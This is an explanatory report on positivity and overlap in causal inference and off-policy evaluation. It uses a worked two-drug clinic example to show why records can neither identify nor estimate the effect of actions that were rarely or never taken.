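# Positivity and overlap: evaluating actions that were rarely or never taken

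## What does it take to learn an action's effect from records of other choices?

Records of past decisions satisfy positivity when whoever made the decisions had some chance of taking each action an analyst wants to evaluate, in every kind of case where the analyst wants to evaluate it. Epidemiologists and economists rely on positivity when they estimate a treatment's effect from observational data, as do computer scientists in off-policy evaluation, which uses the records of one decision rule to judge another. Overlap is the degree to which the cases that received one action resemble the cases that received another, and positivity is the minimum overlap that these methods need.

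An imaginary clinic treats an illness with one of two drugs, A or B. The illness is mild in 80% of its patients and severe in the other 20%. The doctors flip a fair coin to choose the drug for each mild patient, and they always give severe patients A.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Chance of getting B | Recovery rate on A | Recovery rate on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
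| Severe | 20% | 0 | 0.3 | u (unknown) |

If everyone got B, the overall recovery rate would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × u, or 0.56 + 0.2u, where u is the recovery rate of severe patients on B. The records contain no data on u because no severe patient ever took B, and more years of the same practice would not add any.

The records do allow a comparison of A and B among mild patients, but severe patients have to be left out of it. Across the whole clinic, 70% of patients on B recovered and 50% of those on A, a gap of 20 points. Among mild patients the gap is 10 points. The clinic-wide gap is larger because every severe patient is in the A group, which lowers that group's recovery rate. Severity here is a confounder, a variable that affects both which action a case gets and how the case turns out.

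### Potential outcomes and the three assumptions

Statisticians usually set up the problem with potential outcomes. Each patient has one outcome that would follow from A, written Y(A), and one that would follow from B, written Y(B). The effect of choosing B over A for that patient is the difference, Y(B) − Y(A). A patient takes only one drug, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) therefore describes causal estimation as, in a sense, a missing-data problem. Individual effects usually can't be estimated because of this. Average effects over a population are easier to estimate, and the standard approach relies on three assumptions.

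Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome equals the potential outcome for the drug the patient actually took. This is nearly trivial for a pill, but not when one label covers several different actions. In the textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) imagine a man who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but not if he gains it by eating more, so "gaining 20 kilograms" has no single potential outcome. The usual notation also requires that one patient's treatment not affect other patients' outcomes, which is doubtful for vaccines, according to the University of Oxford lecture notes *Causal assumptions*.

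Exchangeability means that, within each kind of case, the patients who got one drug and those who got the other would have done equally well on average if they had all taken the same drug. It is also called "unconfoundedness" or "no unmeasured confounding". The coin ensures this for the mild patients. Suppose the doctors had steered nonsmokers towards B. The B group would then have recovered more often regardless of the drug's effect, and comparing 0.7 with 0.6 would mix that effect with the effect of smoking. Recording who smokes would fix this problem, but not any other unrecorded difference between the groups. No data set can confirm exchangeability, because testing it would require patients' outcomes on the drug they did not take.

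The textbook definition of positivity requires every drug in the comparison to have a probability above zero in every kind of patient in the population. The condition holds for the clinic's mild patients but not for its severe ones. Hernán and Robins note that it applies only to the variables that exchangeability requires and only to the population under study. An analyst therefore doesn't have to check whether blue-eyed patients had a chance of each drug if eye color has no bearing on recovery, and can ignore severe patients if the question is only about mild ones. Positivity is the only one of the three assumptions that data can partly check. An analyst can count the severe patients on B and find none, but in a small sample a zero count might mean that doctors give the drug rarely rather than never.

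In an ideal randomized experiment, all three conditions hold by design. With observational records, the analyst has to argue that they hold, and Hernán and Robins call them "often heroic".

### Propensities and policies

For a choice between two treatments, Rosenbaum and Rubin defined the propensity score as the probability that a unit receives the first, given its observed covariates (the characteristics measured before treatment). They proved that adjusting for this one number is enough to remove the bias due to all the observed covariates, which is much simpler than adjusting for dozens of them separately. The definition extends easily to any number of actions. A propensity is the probability of a given action in a given kind of case. In the clinic, A and B each have a propensity of 0.5 for mild patients, while for severe patients A has a propensity of 1 and B has a propensity of 0. In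 a randomized trial, the experimenters know the propensities because they set them. Elsewhere, analysts almost always have to estimate them.

A full set of propensities forms a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each kind of case. The behavior policy is the one that produced the data. In this example, it flips a coin for mild patients and gives A to severe ones. The target policy is the one to be evaluated, such as giving B to everyone. When a computer system makes and records the choices, researchers usually call the behavior policy the logging policy.

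This vocabulary comes from the study of contextual bandits, in which a system sees a case (the context), takes one action, receives one reward and moves on to the next case. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, use the example of a streaming platform that recommends one item to each visitor who opens its home page. The reward is 1 if the visitor streams the item and 0 otherwise. The clinic has the same structure, with a patient as the visitor, a drug as the item and recovery as the stream. The two settings also share notation. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives each case one potential outcome per action, and the log contains only the outcome for the action taken. Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, treat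 the bandit problem as causal inference without a time dimension and state the same three assumptions for it.

In practice, the analyst knows more about how the platform makes choices than about how a doctor does. The platform randomizes with its own software, so it knows each propensity exactly. Exchangeability is also a much safer assumption for the platform. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) notes that it holds whenever the record includes every variable the logging system used. Medical records may not meet this condition, because a doctor may react to a patient's pallor without writing it down.

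### Positivity in its general form

With two policies in hand, the condition has a more exact statement: whatever the target policy might do in a case, the behavior policy must sometimes do. Write π(a | x) for the probability that the target policy takes action a in a case of kind x, and b(a | x) for the behavior policy's probability of the same action. Positivity then requires, for every kind of case that occurs:

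if π(a | x) > 0, then b(a | x) > 0.

The general form can require much less than the textbook form. Suppose a new policy gives B to mild patients and A to severe ones. The textbook form fails because severe patients had no chance of receiving B, but the general form holds because the new policy never gives them B either. The new policy's recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, compared with 0.58 under the clinic's present practice, and the clinic can establish this improvement without knowing u. Positivity is therefore a relation between the policy that produced the records and the policy being evaluated, so the same records may support evaluating one target policy but not another.

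If a target policy prescribes exactly one action in each situation, the condition has to be checked only for that action. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026), which compares rules for when patients should leave intensive care, requires that clinicians discharged at least one patient in every state where a rule prescribes discharge, and kept at least one in every state where it prescribes keeping the patient. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022) add that the behavior policy must involve some chance in any state where it differs from the target policy. If it always took the same action there, it would never take the one the target policy prescribes.

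Some target policies satisfy positivity automatically. Wen, Marcus and Young (2023), in *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process*, study PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. Comparing "always treat" with "never treat" requires both treated and untreated people at every level of the recorded history, but some people have almost no chance of starting the drug. Wen and colleagues cite an alternative from the statistician Edward Kennedy, which multiplies each person's odds of treatment by a fixed factor. Doubling the odds of B in the clinic raises its probability from 1/2 to 2/3 for mild patients and leaves it at 0 for severe ones, so the new policy never gives B to patients who had no chance of getting it under the old one. However, the analyst then learns only what would happen if B were used somewhat more often, which is very different from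 giving B to everyone.

The names vary by field. Reinforcement learning researchers use "coverage", *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024) uses "common support", and Douglas and colleagues use "weak overlap". "Strong overlap" has two meanings. Douglas and colleagues use it to mean that every action has a probability above zero in every context, whether or not the target policy would take that action. *Stable Causal Estimation with Optimal Transport* (2026) uses it to mean that propensities stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. Many papers call this second condition "strict overlap"; this report calls it bounded overlap.

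### Weighting the records

The policies differ, so the records contain the target policy's actions in the wrong proportions. Weighting corrects the proportions. Let p(x) be the share of cases of kind x, and let μ(x, a) be the average recorded outcome of such cases after action a. The value of the target policy, V(π), is the average outcome that would follow from using it. With each sum running over all pairs of x and a that the target policy could produce:

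V(π) = Σ p(x) π(a | x) μ(x, a)

= Σ p(x) b(a | x) × [π(a | x) / b(a | x)] × μ(x, a)

= the average of w × Y under the behavior policy, where w = π(a | x) / b(a | x).

The first line depends on consistency and exchangeability, which let the recorded averages μ replace averages of potential outcomes. The second line multiplies and divides by b, which requires b to be above zero in every term of the sum (positivity). The third line follows because p(x) b(a | x) is the frequency of each pair (x, a) in the records.

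The ratio w is the importance weight. To estimate V(π) from n records, the analyst multiplies each recorded outcome by its weight, adds up the results and divides by n. This is the importance-weighted estimator, or inverse propensity weighting. If the propensities are right and positivity holds, it is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the data collection equals the true value.

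The method works among the mild patients. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, with 500 on each drug, and 300 recover on A and 350 on B. The target policy gives all of them B. Each patient on B gets a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, and each patient on A gets a weight of 0. The estimate is (2 × 350 + 0 × 300) / 1,000 = 0.7, which is the correct recovery rate. In effect, each patient on B stands for two people, one who got B and one who could equally well have got it. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the method gives more weight to people whose treatment group has fewer people like them than randomization would have produced.

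A patient with a propensity of 0.01 would get a weight of 100, and a few such patients could dominate the estimate. Positivity is enough to identify the effect in principle, but *Stable Causal Estimation with Optimal Transport* observes that many arguments for weighting effectively rely on a stronger condition, bounded overlap, to keep the estimate stable.

Weighted estimates can go astray in small samples even when the propensities are moderate. Suppose the clinic has only ten mild patients, the coin gives B to seven of them, and six of those recover. The estimate is then 2 × 6 / 10 = 1.2, a recovery rate of 120%. The trouble is that the weights add up to 14, when on average they should add up to 10. The self-normalized estimator divides by the sum of the weights in place of the number of records:

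Σ w × Y / Σ w.

For the ten patients this gives 12 / 14, or about 0.86, which is the share of the patients on B who recovered. Because the result is a weighted average of recorded outcomes, it cannot fall outside their range. Gupta and colleagues note another advantage, which is that adding a constant to every outcome shifts the self-normalized estimate by exactly that constant. The plain version does not guarantee this. Self-normalizing introduces some bias in finite samples, but the bias vanishes as the data grow. In the simulations in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023), self-normalizing reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, while in others it changed little or made the error slightly worse.

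Neither version works for the director who wants to give B to everyone. Suppose the records include 250 severe patients as well as the original 1,000 mild ones. The severe patients all took A, so they all get a weight of zero. The plain estimate is 700 / 1,250 = 0.56, which would be right only if no severe patient recovered on B. The self-normalized estimate is 700 / 1,000 = 0.7, which would be right only if severe patients did as well on B as mild ones. Neither calculation produces an error message, because every recorded action has a propensity above zero and so nothing is divided by zero. An action is unsupported in a given kind of case if its propensity there is zero, as B's is for severe patients. Douglas and colleagues show that, for each unsupported action, the plain estimator leaves out the share of such cases times the target policy's probability of the action times the action's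 average reward in those cases. For the clinic, this is 0.2 × 1 × u, where u is the average reward of B for severe patients.

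## Why can more data not reveal the value of an action that was never taken?

Suppose there are two possible versions of the clinic. In World 0, drug B never cures a severe patient, so u = 0. In World 1, it always does, so u = 1. Everything else is the same, including how the doctors choose drugs. Each patient leaves one record of severity, drug and outcome, and the table gives the probability of each possible record.

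| Record | Probability in World 0 | Probability in World 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, A, recovered | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mild, A, not recovered | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mild, B, recovered | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Mild, B, not recovered | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Severe, A, recovered | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Severe, A, not recovered | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Severe, B, recovered | 0.2 × 0 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Severe, B, not recovered | 0.2 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 0.2 × 0 × 0 = 0 |

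The two columns match because u enters only the last two rows, where it is multiplied by a propensity of zero. If patients arrive independently, the probability of a set of records is the product of the probabilities of the individual records, so it is also the same in both worlds, however many patients the set covers. Yet giving B to everyone would produce a recovery rate of 0.56 in World 0 and 0.76 in World 1. Any method that estimates this rate from the records alone will produce the same distribution of estimates in both worlds, so it can't be right in both.

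Whatever number a method returns, its distances from 0.56 and 0.76 add up to at least 0.20. Its average error must therefore be at least 0.10 in one of the two worlds, at every sample size. Always answering 0.66 gives an error of exactly 0.10 in each world, so no analysis of the records can beat that fixed guess in the worst case. The same argument works with less extreme values of u, such as 0.2 and 0.5, so it still applies if a doctor is sure that B is neither useless nor a perfect cure.

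Statisticians say in this situation that the data do not identify u. Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) define the term formally in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*. An effect is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two worlds that satisfy the assumptions and differ in the effect also differ in the distribution of their data. Identification concerns what unlimited data would determine, while estimation concerns how close an analyst can get with n records. Cai and colleagues explain that estimation is harder because, if an estimator's average answer approached the truth as n grew, the limit of that average would identify the effect. No such estimator can therefore exist where identification fails.

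Proofs of non-identification usually compare two worlds in this way, and both worlds must satisfy the analyst's assumptions. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) notes that two models that violate positivity may agree on the data and disagree on the effect, even though the data would identify that effect if positivity held. Such a pair does not prove non-identification in an analysis that assumes positivity. The pair is valid for the clinic because positivity fails there.

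The argument also applies outside medicine. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts models, neural networks in which a router picks among many component networks called experts. Wang and colleagues ask what an expert would do with inputs the router never sends it. Their proof compares two sets of experts that behave identically on the inputs the router sends them but differently on other inputs. Both sets produce the same data, so Wang and colleagues conclude that more samples from the same router would not help tell them apart.

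### Sampling error and confounding are different problems

Sampling error shrinks as records accumulate. If the doctors gave B to 1% of severe patients, 10,000 severe patients would include about 100 on B, and 40,000 would include about 400, which would halve the typical error in estimating u. Wang and colleagues prove a matching limit for rare actions. When an action has a constant probability β, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than 1/√(nβ). This limit is larger when β is small, but it still falls as n grows. When β is zero, the expected number of examples, nβ, is zero for every n. *Positivity* (2022) treats a true propensity of zero as a problem of identifiability and a chance shortage of examples as one of estimability.

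There is also no confounding here, because the doctors look only at severity, which the records include. Exchangeability holds trivially among the severe patients because they all got A, so there is no second group that could differ. Recording a missing confounder can repair a biased comparison, but recording more about the severe patients would not reveal u. Splitting them by age or blood pressure would only produce more groups with no one on B.

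Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, gives an example in which positivity is the only assumption that fails. Some tertiary hospitals, which provide specialized care, adopt a program meant to reduce newborn deaths, but no hospitals of other types do. The program has no effect on deaths in the tertiary hospitals. An analyst who compares hospitals within each type will notice that none of the other hospitals adopted the program. But a regression that adjusts for hospital type gives an estimated effect of zero, with no sign that the estimate applies only to tertiary hospitals.

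The same thing happens in the clinic. Suppose an analyst fits a regression with one term for the drug and one for severity:

recovery rate = 0.6 + 0.1 × (1 if on B) − 0.3 × (1 if severe).

This regression exactly reproduces the three observed recovery rates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. It also predicts a rate of 0.4 for severe patients on B, which would make the overall rate 0.64 if everyone got B. That prediction assumes B raises the recovery rate of severe patients by 0.1, a figure that comes entirely from mild patients. If the regression included a term that let the drug's effect vary with severity, it could not make this prediction, because the data could not determine the extra coefficient. Checking the errors of the regression without that term would not expose the problem, because it fits the observed groups perfectly.

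### Conditional expectations on events of probability zero

Probability theory has its own account of the gap. The elementary formula for the recovery rate of severe patients on B is

P(recovered | severe, B) = P(severe, B, recovered) / P(severe, B) = 0 / 0,

which is undefined. (Decision theory runs into a similar quotient when an agent is certain that it won't take some action.) The general theory avoids the division. It defines the conditional expectation of an outcome Y, given the case X and the action A, as any function g(X, A) that contributes the same total as Y does over every event described by X and A. Mild patients on B make up 0.4 of all records, and those who recovered make up 0.28, so g × 0.4 = 0.28 and g must be 0.7. For severe patients on B, the equation is g × 0 = 0. Any number satisfies it.

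Mathematicians call each function that meets the definition a "version" of the conditional expectation. Any two versions agree except on events that have probability zero under the policy that generated the data. The disagreement is harmless under that policy, because those events never occur. It matters when the analyst uses the function to predict results under a different policy, where the same events may be common. For example, "severe and on B" has probability 0 under the clinic's present practice and 0.2 under a policy of giving everyone B.

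*A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (Dawid and Constantinou, 2014) gives a small example of this, Counter-example A.1. A first measurement L1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and is followed by a treatment A and a later measurement L2. In the observational regime, which produces the data, nobody gets the treatment (A = 0). In the interventional regime, which the analyst wants to evaluate, everyone gets it (A = 1). In both regimes L2 = L1 + A, so the relation between treatment and result is the same and there is no confounding.

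Dawid and Constantinou then define two functions. The first, W_o, equals L1 when A = 0 and 0 when A = 1. The second, W_s, equals 2 when A = 0 and L1 + 1 when A = 1.

| L1 | A | True L2 | W_o | W_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only the first two rows occur in the observational regime. W_o is correct in both, so it is a valid version of the conditional expectation of L2 in that regime. Only the last two rows occur in the interventional regime, and W_s is correct in both. But the two functions disagree in every row, so neither is valid in both regimes. An analyst who used W_o to predict the average result of treating everyone would get 0, when the correct average is 1.5. If the zeros in W_o's last two rows were replaced with 100, the function would predict 100 and still fit the observational regime just as well.

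One function, L1 + A, is valid in both regimes, but data from the untreated regime cannot identify it because they are equally compatible with W_o and infinitely many other functions.

To rule this out, Dawid and Constantinou require that every event with probability above zero in the interventional regime also have probability above zero in the observational one. This condition, called absolute continuity, is the most general form of positivity. To see why it works, suppose some function W is valid in both regimes, and let V be any version obtained from the observational data. V and W can differ only on an event that has probability zero in the observational regime. By the condition, that event also has probability zero in the interventional regime, so V is valid there too, whichever version the analyst found.

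### How importance weighting fills the gap

The plain importance-weighted estimate in effect treats the missing outcome as zero, and what zero means depends on how the analyst codes the outcomes. Coding recovery as 1 gave the earlier figure of 0.56. If the analyst instead codes failure as 1 and estimates the failure rate, only mild patients on B contribute, and the estimate is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. That implies a recovery rate of 0.76, which would be right only if every severe patient recovered on B. The same method applied to the same records therefore gives the answer for World 0 under the first coding and the answer for World 1 under the second.

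The two estimates should add up to 1, but 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80. In *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, Bourigault and Bourigault (2026) point out that the weighted shares of outcomes on the two sides of a threshold always add up to the average weight, which need not be 1. In the cases they study, positivity holds, so the average weight differs from 1 only by chance. In the clinic, the average weight approaches 0.8 rather than 1 as records are added, because the target policy prescribes an unsupported action for 20% of patients.

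Other codings give stranger results. If the analyst scores failure as 5 and recovery as 6, the weighted average is 0.24 × 5 + 0.56 × 6 = 4.56. Subtracting 5 to return to the original scale gives a recovery rate of −0.44. The self-normalized estimate stays at 0.70 under all these codings, but it is only the recovery rate of mild patients on B.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, state the bias of the plain estimator in general form as their Proposition 1. Let m(x, a) be the average reward that action a would bring in cases of kind x, whether or not anyone ever took it. Then

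bias = −Σ p(x) π(a | x) m(x, a),

with the sum running over the unsupported pairs, those with b(a | x) = 0. For the clinic, this is minus the 0.2u that the plain estimator leaves out. The formula contains no sample size, and Sachdeva and colleagues stress that the problem is bias rather than excessive variance. Capping large weights, a common remedy for noisy estimates, therefore does not address it.

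### Choosing a policy from biased estimates

The bias does more damage when an analyst uses the estimates to choose among policies. Suppose the clinic's director compares giving B to everyone with giving B to mild patients and A to severe ones. The records fully cover the second policy, and its recovery rate is 0.62. If the director codes recovery as 1, the estimate for giving B to everyone is 0.56, so it ranks below the second policy. If the director codes failure as 1, its implied recovery rate is 0.76, so it ranks above. It also ranks above under self-normalization, at 0.70. Which policy is better depends on whether u is above 0.3, the recovery rate of severe patients on A, and none of these calculations provides any information about u.

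Sachdeva and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 how large the resulting loss can be. For each candidate policy, they take the average probability that it assigns to unsupported actions, which they call its support divergence. For B for everyone, this is 0.2. Let D be the largest support divergence among the candidates, let rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and let the logging policy be one of the candidates. For some assignment of rewards, picking the policy with the highest plain estimate can then give a policy that is worse than the best one by at least

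(r_max − r_min) × D,

even with infinite data.

In the proof, every supported action has the lowest reward, r_min, and every unsupported action has the highest, r_max. If rewards can't be negative, no policy's estimate is higher than the logging policy's, because moving probability to unsupported actions adds nothing to the estimate. The procedure can therefore return the logging policy, which earns r_min. A policy with support divergence D would have earned D × r_max + (1 − D) × r_min, so the difference is the stated loss, D × (r_max − r_min).

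That step of the proof fails for negative rewards, because an entry of zero is then higher than the reward the policy earns. When all rewards are zero or below, the opposite assignment, in which every supported action gets the highest reward and every unsupported action gets the lowest, gives the same loss. The estimates can then favor the policy that uses the unsupported actions most.

Sachdeva and colleagues illustrate the danger with rewards between −1 and 0. A good policy has a true value of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Suppose the records fully support the good policy, while the bad one assigns a probability of 0.6 to unsupported actions that each earn −1. By Proposition 1, the bad policy's bias is +0.6, so its estimate is −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1, the same as the good policy's. If the bad policy took such actions slightly more often, its estimate could be higher than the good policy's, and more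 data would only make the analyst more certain of the wrong choice.

This case is probably common in practice. Companies tend to avoid actions they expect to do badly, so the missing actions are likely to be the poor ones, as Sachdeva and colleagues note. The plain estimator in effect gives those actions a reward of zero. This is cautious if zero is the lowest possible reward, but it treats them as the best possible actions if zero is the highest.

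### What would settle u

One remedy is a different behavior policy. Suppose the doctors gave B to a random tenth of severe patients. Among 10,000 patients, about 2,000 would be severe and 200 of those would get B. If 80 of the 200 recovered, the estimate of u would be 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.035. Each of the 80 would have a weight of 10, so they would add 10 × 80 / 10,000 = 0.08 to the plain estimate and raise it from 0.56 to 0.64. A single severe patient on B would be enough to tell World 0 from World 1.

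The other remedy is an assumption that links severe patients on B to cases in the records. Several simple ones are available:

| Assumption about B | Implied u | Recovery rate if everyone gets B |
|---|---|---|
| It multiplies the recovery rate by the same factor in severe patients as in mild ones | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| It adds the same 10 points to the recovery rate in both groups | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| It gives both groups the same recovery rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |

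All three fit the clinic's records perfectly, so the records can't help anyone choose among them. Choosing requires other information, such as knowledge of how the drug works. Results from another hospital that gives B to severe patients could also help, but only if its severe patients respond to B as the clinic's would.

Richer records allow weaker assumptions. Cai and colleagues study the case where confounding is absent and overlap holds in only part of the population. The average effect is then identifiable if and only if all distributions that satisfy the assumptions and match throughout the region of overlap imply the same average outcomes. Suppose the clinic had a severity score from 0 to 100 and gave B only to some of the patients below 60. If the recovery rate on B is a polynomial function of the score, the results below 60 determine the curve above 60 too. That conclusion still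 depends on the assumption, because the results below 60 can't confirm that the same polynomial continues past 60. The polynomial assumption wouldn't help the actual clinic, which has two levels of severity and results for B at only one of them, since infinitely many polynomials pass through a single point.

*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses a more local link. For each case, it averages the logging policy's probabilities over a shrinking neighborhood of similar cases, then compares two actions where both averages are above zero. With a cutoff at 60, this would allow a comparison for patients right at the cutoff, provided that recovery rates don't jump there for some other reason. The comparison would reveal little about a patient with a score of 90. Without new records or an assumption of this kind, the director has only the range from 0.56 to 0.76,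 which follows from u being a probability.

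## How does an impossible treatment differ from a rare one?

Suppose the clinic's doctors gave drug B to one severe patient in fifty instead of to none. With unlimited records, we could then learn u, the recovery rate of severe patients on B. But a small sample might contain no severe patients who took B, just as if the doctors never prescribed it to them.

| Violation of positivity | Propensity | Other names | Medical example |
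|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Exactly zero, for whatever reason | Theoretical, deterministic | A drug that every doctor in a hospital avoids out of habit |
| Structural (one type of strict violation) | Zero because of a rule, a law, biology or the meaning of the treatment | Often also "deterministic" | Hysterectomy for a person born without a uterus, or a drug that guidelines forbid |
| Practical | Above zero, but so small that the sample holds few or no examples | Near, random, stochastic | A permitted drug that doctors seldom choose |

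The names in the third column are not exact synonyms. Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, counts a merely rare treatment as a near-violation, but *Positivity* defines a stochastic violation by an empty cell, meaning a combination of case and action with no examples in the sample. Its definition of deterministic positivity also sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.01, a propensity of 0.001 violates the condition even though the treatment is possible, so the condition is really bounded overlap.

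### Three reasons for a zero

Some treatments are impossible for some people. A surgeon can't remove the uterus of a person born without one, so that person has no potential outcome under hysterectomy and no unknown number like u to estimate. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* uses the similar example of hysterectomy in biological males. An analyst can exclude such people without losing anything, because no doctor will ever have to decide whether to give them a hysterectomy.

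A rule may also forbid a treatment that doctors could physically give. In *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025) give the example of stroke guidelines, under which patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally not eligible for thrombolysis, a drug treatment that dissolves clots. These patients still have a potential outcome under thrombolysis, and whether it is worth asking about depends on the reason for the rule. Few people need an estimate of what penicillin does to patients who are allergic to it. But if a time limit exists only because nobody has tested later treatment, a guideline committee may want to know the effect beyond the limit, and records made under the rule can't provide it.

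*Positivity* notes that some allergic patients get penicillin by mistake despite the rule against it, so their propensity isn't quite zero. These few cases would probably be poor evidence, because patients who get the drug anyway may differ from other allergic patients in ways the records omit, such as having a doubtful allergy diagnosis.

Finally, doctors may never have chosen a treatment that was open to them. If the clinic's doctors give severe patients A purely out of habit, the violation is strict but not structural, and it would end if they changed their habit. The question about u is then worth asking, because the director could adopt B at any time.

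Sometimes the probability of receiving a treatment is zero only temporarily, because the treatment is not yet available. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* compares two drugs for multiple sclerosis, natalizumab and fingolimod, among patients who could have received either. A separate analysis added patients from before fingolimod became available, and its results differed from those of the main analysis more than the results of any other choice tested. The comparison still makes sense for today's patients, so the remedy is to leave the earlier ones out.

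### How chance produces an empty cell

If severe patients get B with probability 0.02, the probability that none of 20 severe patients gets B is 0.98^20, or about 67%. With 200 severe patients, it is 0.98^200, or about 2%.

An empty cell is therefore weak evidence that a treatment is impossible. *Positivity* gives an example in which one group contains 15 people who took an action and none who didn't. If the true chance of not taking it were 1%, this would happen in 86% of samples of that size, compared with all of them if the chance were zero. Even if none of 200 severe patients received B, that would only rule out propensities above about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. To tell an impossible treatment from a rare one, the analyst has to know something about how the doctors choose.

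Whether software reveals the gap can depend on a technical setting. *Positivity* describes estimating propensities for the same example with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The forest gives usable propensities when each final branch of a tree must hold at least ten people. With a minimum of five, it can give a propensity of zero, which makes the weighting formula divide by zero.

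The location of a chance gap also matters. Churilov and colleagues consider a study in which treated and untreated patients overlap at ages 56 to 65 and 71 to 80, but not at 66 to 70. They recommend cautious interpolation across this gap, since there are data on both sides. If there is no overlap below age 56, an estimate for those younger patients would be an extrapolation, and they suggest restricting the study to older patients.

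A cell with one or two patients is not much better than an empty one. Suppose the clinic has 100 patients, 20 of them severe, and u is 0.4, so the true recovery rate with B for everyone is 0.64. Each severe patient on B gets a weight of 1 / 0.02 = 50. In about 85% of samples, no severe patient recovers on B, and the plain weighted estimate averages 0.56. In the other 15%, each severe patient who recovers on B adds 50 / 100 = 0.5, so the estimate averages 1.06 or more. The estimator is unbiased only because occasional overestimates of at least 42 points balance frequent underestimates of 8 points.

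### Identified but hard to estimate

More records would solve the clinic's problem eventually. To measure how many it needs, statisticians use the semiparametric efficiency bound. This is the lowest variance, multiplied by the sample size n, that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples without assuming a particular shape for the outcomes or propensities. For the average outcome if everyone got action a, the bound is

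E[σ²(X, a) / b(a | X)] + Var[μ(X, a)],

where σ²(X, a) is the variance of the outcome among cases of kind X after action a, and E and Var are the mean and variance over the population. The propensity b(a | X) is in the denominator, so rare actions raise the bound.

With u = 0.4 and a propensity of 0.02, the clinic's mild patients contribute 0.8 × 0.21 / 0.5 = 0.336 to the first term, and its severe patients contribute 0.2 × 0.24 / 0.02 = 2.4. The second term is about 0.014, so the bound is about 2.75. With 1,000 patients, the lowest achievable standard error is √(2.75 / 1,000), or about 0.052. If the doctors flipped a coin for severe patients too, the bound would be about 0.45, and the clinic would need about a sixth as many patients for the same precision.

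The bound can be infinite even when every propensity is above zero. Suppose the clinic measured severity on a continuous scale, and its patients' propensities for B followed a uniform distribution on (0, 1). Positivity holds because every patient has some chance of getting B. However, the average inverse propensity is

∫₀¹ (1/b) db = ∞.

If the integral starts at 0.01 instead of 0, it equals about 4.6. Starting at 0.0001 doubles it to 9.2, and it grows without limit as the starting point approaches 0. As long as outcomes vary among patients with tiny propensities, the efficiency bound is infinite as well. The largest weight also grows with the sample size. Among 10,000 patients, the smallest propensity of anyone who got B is typically around 0.014, which gives a weight of about 70. Among a million, it is around 0.0014, which gives a weight of about 700.

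*Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* (2024) uses the term "limited overlap" for cases where propensities come arbitrarily close to zero or one but the data still identify the effect. Khan and Tamer (2010), in *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation*, showed that estimators cannot achieve the usual "root-n" rate, at which errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, when identification depends on arbitrarily large weights. The effect is then "irregularly identified", meaning that unlimited data would determine it, but only through groups of cases with vanishingly small probability.

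How much slower the error shrinks depends on how common tiny propensities are. Ma and Wang (2018), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, describe how common they are with a number γ. The share of cases with a propensity below x is roughly proportional to x^(γ − 1), so a uniform distribution has γ = 2, and a smaller γ means more tiny propensities. Their results imply the following for the plain weighted estimator.

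| γ | Typical error shrinks in proportion to | Records needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 2 (uniform) | Slightly slower than n^(−1/2) | Slightly more than 4 times |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |

When γ is below 2, the estimator's errors don't follow a bell curve, even in large samples. Their distribution can be lopsided, and the usual confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side is unreliable. Ma and Wang note that the standard bootstrap, which resamples the data to measure uncertainty, also fails in this case.

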